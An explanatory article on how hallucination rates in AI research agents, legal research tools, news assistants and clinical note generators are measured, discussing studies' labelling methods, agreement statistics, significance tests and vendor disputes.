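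The judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 65% to 75%, with overlapping margins of error, so the test could not show that an expensive judge was better than a cheap one. But the judges differed in strictness. The pages supported 18% of the claims, while the published F1 and kappa scores imply that Claude Opus 4.6 would have reported about 15% and GPT-5.4-mini about 26%.

Low citation recall can result from citation errors as well as hallucinations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems in which several LLM agents search, take notes and write the report. They traced each unsupported sentence back through the agents' saved inputs and outputs to find which agent introduced the error. If that agent's input did not support the sentence, they counted a hallucination. Otherwise they counted a citation error, such as a dropped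 citation.

| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

Multiplying the share of unsupported sentences by the share of errors that are hallucinations gives a rough hallucination rate of 13% for AI-Q and 8% for MS-Agent. MS-Agent's recall was half that of AI-Q, but many of its failures were clerical, as its reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached a made-up statistic to a real page. These estimates come from only 20 research questions, and the automated labels matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences.

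Hirsch and colleagues also tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. Telling the report-writing agent not to use uncited information raised recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it excerpts from the pages instead of other agents' notes raised recall to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so part of that improvement could be due to chance.

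## Legal research tools and news assistants: answers labelled by experts

A court opinion may not support a legal answer even if it contains the exact words the answer cites it for. The words may be the losing side's argument, or a higher court may since have overruled the decision. Recognising this takes legal knowledge, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues graded every answer by hand in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) instead of using an automated check like SourceCheckup.

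The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, tested three commercial tools that use RAG in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

The researchers preregistered their 202 questions, filing the list before testing so that they could not later pick the ones that caused the most errors. They reworded a few afterwards, but leaving those out lowers the hallucination rates by only one to four percentage points.

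| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private person sue under a certain section of the Voting Rights Act in the Eighth Circuit? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case saying that a pedestrian who blocks sunlight from solar panels can be charged with theft. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a given case? |

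### Two labels for each answer

Experts labelled each answer for correctness. For correct answers, they also labelled whether the cited authority supports the answer. The table shows how the labels apply to answers about whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage.

| Answer | Labels | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing the case that established the right | correct, grounded | accurate |
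| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | correct, misgrounded | hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | correct, ungrounded | incomplete |
| No | incorrect | hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | refusal | incomplete |

Groundedness here is a stricter standard than faithfulness. If the search returns a case from the wrong state and the model reports it accurately, the answer is faithful but misgrounded. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

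One false statement makes an answer incorrect, even if the statement is irrelevant to the question. A citation with the year off by one therefore counts the same as reporting the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided.

### Agreement between labellers

Three people labelled the answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and did not see the others' labels, then labelled a sample of 48 answers. The fourth person's labels matched the originals 85.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

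Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which the labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same number of each label at random. This correction matters most when errors are rare. In the made-up example below, two people label 100 answers from each of two applications.

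| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hallucinated | 40 | 1 |
| Only the first says hallucinated | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says hallucinated | 5 | 5 |
| Both say sound | 50 | 89 |
| **Raw agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | 50.5% | 88.7% |
| **Kappa** | 0.80 | 0.11 |

In the second application, each person flags six answers, but they agree on only one of them. Raw agreement is still 90% because almost every answer is sound and both people pass most of them. The 88.7% is the product of the two people's shares of "hallucinated" labels (0.06 × 0.06) plus the product of their shares of "sound" labels (0.94 × 0.94). Reporting only the 90% would hide that the two people barely agree on what a hallucination is.

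In the legal study, the published figures imply chance agreement of about 37%, so chance would account for less than half of the 85.4% agreement. With only 48 answers, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa also counts it as agreement when both labellers make the same mistake, such as overlooking an overruled case.

### Rates by tool and type of question

The percentages below come from Magesh and colleagues' counts. The last four rows give the hallucination rate for each type of question.

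| | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 20% | 42% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| **Hallucinated** | **17%** | **17%** | **33%** | **43%** |
| Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 46% | 44% | 47% |
| General legal research | 20% | 14% | 34% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time | 19% | 26% | 41% | 49% |
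| False premise | 18% | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 13% | 17% | 57% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's is that low because it gave no complete answer to most questions. When it did give one, it hallucinated nearly half the time. With 202 questions, the margin of error on the overall rates is five to seven percentage points.

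Search did not help with every kind of question. On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, Westlaw's tool hallucinated nine times, while GPT-4, answering without search, hallucinated once. On ten questions about who wrote an opinion, GPT-4 was wrong nine times. Westlaw's tool was never wrong, but nine of its ten answers were incomplete.

Westlaw's high rate is probably due in part to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as mistaking a party's argument for the court's ruling, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Lexis+ AI therefore had more to gain from better search than from better reasoning, and the reverse was true of Westlaw.

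### Leaving out correct answers with bad citations

Some users may care only about whether an answer is true. For them, the relevant rate would leave out misgrounded answers, which are correct but cite the wrong authority. The published counts combine these with false answers, so the narrower rate depends on an unknown share:

$$\text{rate of false answers} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - m)$$

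where *m* is the share of hallucinated answers that are correct but misgrounded. If *m* is a quarter, Westlaw's rate falls from 33% to 25% and Lexis+ AI's from 17% to 13%. If it is half, they fall to 16% and 8%. The share may also differ between tools. If half of Westlaw's hallucinations were misgrounded and none of Lexis+ AI's were, the two tools would have almost the same rate of false answers.

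The 20 hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues describe in detail suggest that the share is small, because all of them appear to misstate the law or what a court decided and so would count under either definition. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and clear falsehoods do that better than misplaced citations.

A still narrower definition counts only citations to cases that don't exist. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues say is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When they asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer who clicked the link would find a real case and might not check which judge wrote the opinion.

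### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that this was the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches a collection of how-to guides and checklists, and the company had designed it to decline questions outside that collection.

The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had denied their requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). The published article reports that the company denied three requests and gave access after the first results were out. Thomson Reuters says it gave access a few days before they came out, when it saw an advance copy. The researchers tested the Westlaw tool in late May and added the results to the study.

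The objection fairly explains Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete answers. It doesn't excuse the 34 hallucinated ones, since a tool designed to decline such questions should have done so. The product Thomson Reuters recommended instead gave about twice as many accurate answers but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

Thomson Reuters then said its own testing showed accuracy of about 90%, "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the study's, but it still advertised a finding from the study's first version that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as "Thomson Reuters product". Lexis+ AI was accurate about 1.5 times as often as the Westlaw tool.

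Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions do not represent what lawyers typically ask, which only the vendors know. They made the questions difficult because lawyers most need research on hard questions, and because they wanted to test the claim that RAG had solved hallucination.

A different mix of the same four question types could not raise Westlaw's accuracy from 42% to 90%, however, because even on its best type, false premises, it was accurate only 73% of the time. Leaving out incomplete answers raises its overall accuracy to only 56%. If the 42% and 90% figures are both right, customers must ask much easier questions within each type, or Thomson Reuters must define accuracy more leniently.

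The rates are also old. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products tested were older versions. A February 2026 review, LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, still charted the 2024 rates for both companies. These rates are good evidence against the vendors' 2024 claims, but weak evidence about their current products.

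### News assistants graded by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used expert labels on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In that study, 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The organisers chose 30 questions from a list of real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They preferred questions that the most broadcasters had covered and did not consider difficulty. Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions into their own language and put them to all four assistants in late May and early June 2025. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their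 sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer. They rated each answer on accuracy, direct quotes, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. On each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader, whereas clinical severity labels grade possible harm to a patient.

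Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table gives the share of answers with significant issues. Some of these figures are calculated from the published counts.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
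| Direct quotes (answers with quotes only) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue because of problems with its sourcing, but it had the fewest with a significant factual error. The EBU and BBC's own figure for accuracy problems combines factual errors with misquotations, and is between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

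Project teams at the broadcasters checked every significant issue before the results were published. This would have removed false alarms, but teams that reviewed only flagged problems would not have found those the journalists missed. The report's methodology includes no kappa or other measure of agreement, which is a real gap because journalists in 18 countries had to decide what would "materially" mislead someone. If two journalists each flagged a random 20% of answers for accuracy, they would agree on 68% of all answers by chance.

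### Which of these problems are hallucinations

The 45% is not a hallucination rate, although some of the problems it counts are hallucinations.

- **Accuracy:** A significant factual error is a hallucination in the sense of a false statement. Some of these errors were faithful to an outdated source. Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.
- **Direct quotes:** An invented or altered quote is a hallucination under either definition, because the source does not contain it and the person did not say it. Perplexity invented two quotes about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors and altered a third.
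- **Sourcing:** This category is mixed. A claim that the cited page does not support is unfaithful to that page. An answer with no links at all may be entirely true, but it counts here too.
- **Added opinions:** Attributing a view to a broadcaster that never expressed it is a hallucination.
- **Opinion presented as fact:** This is usually a failure of attribution. The opinion may be accurately reported apart from the missing name.
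- **Context:** Leaving something out is not a hallucination, however misleading the result.

The study's closest figure to a hallucination rate is therefore the 20% of answers with a significant problem in their facts or quotes. This figure excludes minor errors, as well as true statements that the cited source does not support.

The share of answers with significant issues varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

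### Comparison with the first BBC round

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Only the BBC's own answers can be compared across the two rounds, with 362 in the first and 237 in the second.

| Significant issues in BBC answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

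The fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance. The fall in issues of any type is too large for that, but it may not mean that the assistants improved. The organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. But the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which might have hidden some improvement.

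DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that after the second round, the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, the EBU's campaign still relied on the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The free version of ChatGPT tested for those figures ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

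Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a separate audit of six chatbots that suggests one reason why rates might vary by language. The questions were based on six regional BBC services, five of which publish in languages other than English, but nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. The chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi. English-language sources may report different figures from local ones.

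### Asking the same question every day

The legal researchers asked each tool each question once. They note that the same question can produce a different answer the next time, and that the tools' answers changed even during the study.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, built a benchmark around this problem. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Fact-checkers labelled the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

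Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Its summary shows that answers can change from day to day, but not how often, because it gives no overall error rate.

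Asking each question once can give a fair estimate of the average error rate, but it can't show how the errors are spread. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers 20% of the time. It might always get the same fifth of questions wrong, or it might get any question wrong on one day in five. A tester who asked 20 questions once would find about four errors either way. If the tester asked the same questions every day for ten days, the first chatbot would still be wrong on only four of them, while the second would be wrong at least once on about 18. Asking again would help a user of the second chatbot but not a user of the first.

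Repetition also does less for the margin of error than the number of answers suggests. If a tester draws *n* questions at random and asks each one *k* times, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B + \frac{W}{k}\right)$$

where *B* is how much the chance of an error varies between questions and *W* is the average variance when the same question is repeated. Asking more often shrinks only the second part. With 22 questions asked once, the standard error is 8.5 percentage points for both chatbots. After 70 days, it falls to about 1 point for the second chatbot but stays at 8.5 for the first, even though the tester now has 1,540 answers to label.

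The EBU and BBC's results have the same limitation. Their 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, each asked of every assistant up to 23 times in various languages. A margin of error calculated as if the answers were independent would be under two points, which is too narrow for a claim about news questions in general.

Evaluators who want an overall rate should therefore usually spend their labelling budget on new questions. Repeating questions is more useful for comparing two versions of an application, because when an answer goes from right to wrong between versions, the old version may also have got that question wrong on some days. Asking each question several times on the same day helps separate this random variation from changes over time, such as a model update, new search results or a change in the facts.

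## Clinical notes: severity labels across 18 prompt and workflow versions

Some doctors now use AI to turn consultation transcripts into clinical notes. Another doctor may later rely on a note without having heard the consultation, so an invented referral matters far more than getting the length of a cough wrong by a week. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which doctors checked such notes sentence by sentence and labeled each error by whether it could affect the patient's care. Most of the experiments tested a different prompt or workflow with the same model, a 2023 version of GPT-4.

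### How the doctors labelled the notes

Each experiment covered 25 transcripts, which makes 450 notes in all. Nearly all the transcripts came from PriMock57, a public collection of mock consultations in primary care. The researchers recruited 50 doctors, paid them £5 per note and required them to pass a questionnaire on the labelling rules. They also built a labelling program, CREOLA, which highlights the closest matching sentences in the transcript and the note. Labelling had four steps:

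1. Two doctors checked every sentence in the note. If the transcript did not support it, they labelled it a hallucination.
2. They also checked every sentence in the transcript. If it was clinically relevant and missing from the note, they labelled it an omission.
3. They labelled an error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it, and "minor" otherwise.
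4. If the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decided.

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors, as a share of errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
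| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over very different experiments, including some that no company would put into use. Experiment 5 produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Without it, the rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length. The total of 450 notes also appears to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison, since the count only reaches 450 if all 18 experiments are included.

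Two doctors can both miss the same error. The article doesn't report kappa or how many errors each doctor found alone. Those counts would help to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose doctor A finds 60 errors, doctor B finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. B found two-thirds of the errors A found. If B also found two-thirds of all errors, there are 75 in total, and both doctors missed five. The true number missed would probably be higher, because errors that are hard for one doctor to spot are usually hard for the other.

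### Types of error and where they occurred

Asgari and colleagues sorted the hallucinations into four types. The examples are shortened from theirs.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 (43%) | The note plans an urgent referral to the emergency department, which nobody mentioned. |
| Negation | 56 (29%) | The note says "No other significant symptoms", but the patient reported tiredness and feeling hot. |
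| Context | 33 (17%) | The note places mould and dust in the patient's workplace, but they are in the patient's home. |
| Causality | 20 (10%) | The note says chest pain is possibly due to stress, which the doctor never suggested. |

The researchers were most concerned about negations, because a reader who has only the note may be unable to tell which version is true. The types overlap. For example, a sentence saying that smoking possibly worsens a patient's cough is given as an example of both fabrication and causality. One reviewer described that sentence as accurate but not explicitly mentioned, so the labels measure faithfulness to the transcript rather than factuality.

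Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists tests, prescriptions and follow-up for colleagues and patients to act on. The article gives 21% for the plan, 10.5% for the assessment and 5.2% for symptoms. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of errors only if they are shares of all 191 hallucinations, which implies that 40 of the 84 major ones, nearly half, were in the plan, 20 in the assessment and 10 in symptoms. A doctor with little time to review a draft should probably start with the plan.

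### Omissions

A model could avoid hallucinations by writing almost nothing, but counting omissions would reveal this. One major omission was the fact that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs of cigarettes a day. Another was the advice to call back straight away if a pregnancy test was positive. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the current problem, 35% the patient's history or medication, and 10% the explanation and plan.

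The 3.45% omission rate and the 1.47% hallucination rate are hard to compare because the first is a share of transcript sentences and the second is a share of note sentences. Many transcript sentences are greetings or small talk that no note should include, which lowers the omission rate. Per note, omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them are major. That is true of a single error picked at random. But omissions made up 77% of the major errors, so they could well do more harm overall, and a developer who tracked only hallucinations would have missed them.

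Some omissions are also a matter of taste. A summary has to leave things out, and a doctor who knows the patient needs less detail than one who doesn't.

### Grading by likelihood and consequence

The "major" label covers everything from an unnecessary blood test to a fatal drug reaction. Asgari and colleagues therefore graded major errors again, using a scheme inspired by the rules for certifying medical devices. It combines how often an error occurs with how much harm it could do.

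Likelihood has five levels: very low (under 1%), low (1% to 10%), medium (10% to 60%), high (60% to 90%) and very high (over 90%). Consequence depends on the injury and on how many patients it could affect. The table leaves out psychological harm, which the scheme also grades.

| Possible harm | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury, quick recovery | minor | significant |
| Minor injury, slow recovery | significant | considerable |
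| Severe injury, quick recovery | considerable | major |
| Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | major | catastrophic |

Suppose two of 25 notes leave out a serious drug allergy. The likelihood is 8%, which is rated "low", and the consequence could be one patient's death, which is rated "major". A grid then gives the risk level for that combination. "Major" is much worse in this table than as a label for a hallucination, which only has to change the patient's treatment to be called major.

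Samples of 25 notes are too small to show that an error's likelihood is "very low". One error in 25 notes is already a rate of 4%, so an error can be rated "very low" only if it never appears in the sample. Even then, its true rate could be as high as 11%, which is "medium". The scale also measures how often an error gets into a note. Patients are harmed less often than that, because harm occurs only if nobody notices the error and someone acts on it.

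### From sentences to notes

The notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{29} \approx 35\%$$

The same calculation for major hallucinations gives 17%. Both figures are probably too high because hallucinations cluster in the same notes. Experiment 5 averaged more than two hallucinations per note, so many of these must have fallen in notes that already had one. Calculating that experiment separately lowers the 35% figure to 31%, and clustering within the other experiments would lower it further.

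Other researchers count affected documents directly. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 real emergency visits. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%, and only 33% were free of errors. As in the mock consultations, hallucinations were most common in the plan. But the potential for harm averaged only 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. The 42% rate alone would make the summaries seem more dangerous than the harm scores suggest.

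Kornblith also counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations and found them in 10% of summaries. Asgari and colleagues would count a garbled version of something in the transcript as a hallucination. Counting inaccuracies as hallucinations can make a large difference to the rate. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care*, clinicians found 11 errors in AI-written summaries but called only one of them a hallucination. The summary with the hallucination said a doctor had raised a diabetes patient's dose because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose.

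*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* uses Ragas to score each nursing note by the share of its claims that the transcript supports. It counts a note as hallucinated if the score is below 1.00 under a strict rule, or below 0.95 under a relaxed one. Under the relaxed rule, one unsupported claim fails a note with 19 claims but not a note with 20, however serious the error is, so a severity label is a better way to excuse trivial errors.

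### Comparing prompt versions

The table shows five of the versions that Asgari and colleagues tested, each on 25 notes.

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Experiment 8: revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 5: facts extracted first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Experiment 6: output in fixed fields | at most 4 | 61 | 130 |
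| Experiment 11: fixed fields, revised prompt | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt for Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and a request for a very concise note. Experiment 8's prompt dropped the warning and had more specific instructions to include important negative findings (such as no fever), record whether the patient had allergies, keep exact quantities, and mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Experiment 8 also used a different template. The researchers aimed to change one thing at a time, but several things changed between these two experiments, so comparing them can't show which change helped.

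In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Major hallucinations rose to 25, from 4 in Experiment 3. One possible reason is that short facts lose their context, as claims can when Ragas splits an answer, so the model has to infer how they fit together.

#### A test for small counts

The fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 is a 75% reduction, but it could easily be luck. Both versions produced 25 notes. If they were equally good, each of the five errors was as likely to occur in one version as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1, in either direction, is

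$$p = \frac{2 \times (1 + 5)}{2^5} \approx 0.38$$

The 1 is the number of ways all five errors can fall in one version, and the 5 is the number of ways four of them can. There is therefore more than a one-in-three chance that two equally good prompts would differ by at least this much. For 4 against 25, the same method gives a *p* of about 0.0001, so luck is a very poor explanation.

Here are the results for the other large changes.

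| Change | Counts | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3 to 8, major omissions | 24 to 10 | 0.02 |
| Experiment 3 to 8, minor omissions | 114 to 74 | 0.004 |
| Experiment 6 to 11, major omissions | 61 to 0 | far below 0.0001 |
| Experiment 6 to 11, all hallucinations | 4 to 3 | 1 |

The evidence that the new prompts reduced omissions is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues describe the change from 4 to 3 as a 25% reduction, but it is a difference of only one sentence.

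The test treats errors as independent, but one misunderstanding early in a note can produce several wrong sentences, and this clustering makes the *p* values too small. If major omissions came in pairs, 24 against 10 would become 12 against 5, and *p* would rise from 0.02 to 0.14. The result for Experiment 5 is less sensitive to clustering. Even if its errors came in threes, about eight clusters against one would still give a *p* of 0.04.

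A developer can avoid this problem by comparing the versions note by note. For each transcript, the developer records whether the new version's note has more or fewer major errors than the old version's, and ignores ties. Each transcript then counts as one coin toss, however many errors its notes contain. If 12 notes got worse and two got better, *p* would be about 0.01.

Picking the best of many versions can also make the chosen one look better than it is. Apart from Experiment 5, the experiments averaged 3.5 major hallucinations each. If all 17 had that true rate, about two would still show one or none by luck. Experiment 8's single major hallucination is compatible with a true average of up to five or six per 25 notes, which is more than Experiment 3 produced. Running the chosen version on new transcripts would check its result, since any luck in the first run will not carry over.

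Severity labels can also change which version looks better. Experiment 8 had fewer major and minor omissions than Experiment 1, which used the original prompt, but it had slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. A developer who looked only at the total hallucination rate would have kept the original prompt.

### Mock consultations and the vendor's role

All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product was already using the prompts in Experiments 1 and 2. The company's senior clinicians settled disagreements between doctors, and two of the researchers scored the risk of each error. The researchers had a commercial interest in low rates, and deciding whether an error "could" change a patient's management is partly a matter of judgement. But they published their failures as well as their successes, along with all their prompts. The transcripts are also public, so an outside team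 could repeat the labelling.

The consultations were simulated. In real ones, patients interrupt, mumble and bring relatives, and speech recognition makes mistakes. If a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the transcript reads "fifty", a note that repeats "fifty" passes because it matches the transcript. The true error rate of a note-taking product includes these transcription mistakes.

The 12,999 sentences also came from few consultations, because the prompt comparisons reused the same small set of transcripts, much as the EBU and BBC's 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions. The results are therefore better evidence about which prompt was worse than about how often any prompt would fail with other patients.

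GPT-4 has long since been replaced, and a newer model could respond differently to the same prompts. Extracting facts first might even help a model that keeps better track of context. The 1.47% is therefore not a reliable estimate for any current product.

### Comparison with notes written by doctors

Asgari and colleagues say their best versions made fewer major errors than earlier research had found in human notes. The human figures, from Moramarco and colleagues (2022), are one error and four omissions per note. They appear to include errors of every severity, so comparing them with major errors alone favours the model. When errors of every severity are counted, Experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note, and Experiment 11 had 2.2 omissions and 0.12 hallucinations. These rates are still below the human figures, but the two studies used different labellers and different labelling rules.

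Experiment 17 is a fairer comparison. Several of the company's clinicians wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers labelled them the same way as the model's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's. However, doctors normally write notes after seeing the patient, rather than from a transcript.

A doctor can know things that the source text leaves out. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared physician and LLM summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers had no overall preference. The LLM's summaries were more likely to contain errors, but the potential for harm was low. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, the extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, and physicians were just as likely as the LLM to include unsupported information. The researchers suggest that physicians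 may have added new information that was not yet in the record. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may therefore be true, which is much less likely for a model that has only the record.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, human-written summaries of transcribed conversations were more correct than AI-written ones. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs at a Dutch academic hospital and found no significant difference in correctness. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's. A few bad summaries can go unnoticed in an average score, and those may be the ones that reduce a reader's trust.

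### Hospital tools in 2026

Summarising a hospital record is harder than summarising one consultation, because a long stay can produce hundreds of notes. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a summary tool built into hospital records software, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes their results.

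The researchers built an automated detector that checks summaries claim by claim. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' verdicts on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinated, or about seven per summary, compared with 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note in the mock consultations.

The two rates come from different tasks, models, units and scorers. The detector is also the least certain part of the newer figure. It agreed with physicians on all but nine of 295 claims (96.95%), but if 12% of claims are hallucinated, a detector that never flags anything would agree on 88%. If the other summaries had the same pattern of errors, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Five summaries are also too few to represent seven hospitals.

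Yesil Science calls the flagged claims "fabricated", which may be too strong, because the 11.79% figure does not separate serious errors from trivial ones. A hospital could judge the danger to patients much better if even a few hundred of the flagged claims had severity labels.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a tool can skip many of them without losing much, and the low figure doesn't establish Yesil Science's claim that the tool ignores most of the patient's history. Measuring how much relevant information it left out would require counting omissions, as Asgari and colleagues did.

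The summaries also varied between runs. When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Asgari and colleagues limited this variation by setting the model's randomness to zero, which an evaluator may not be able to do with a commercial tool.

#### Errors that survive review

The harm from errors in AI drafts depends on how many of them doctors catch. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, physicians rated 75 of 208 AI summaries negatively. Their written comments on 147 summaries mentioned omissions 46 times and hallucinations five times. Hallucinations may have been rare, but this count excludes any that physicians didn't notice.

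A pilot at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, suggests that doctors miss some errors when they review AI drafts. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones across 100 admissions. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. Polished writing may have made the junior doctors less careful.

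Eleven physicians on a 24-bed unit at Stanford received AI-written summaries by email every morning for ten weeks (Stanford University, 2026). According to epocrates, the researchers concluded that such systems could enter clinical care "with minimal safety risk". Their safety data came from the physicians' own reports, which would miss any error the physicians overlooked. A hospital could find those errors by having other doctors label a sample of both the drafts and the final, signed notes.

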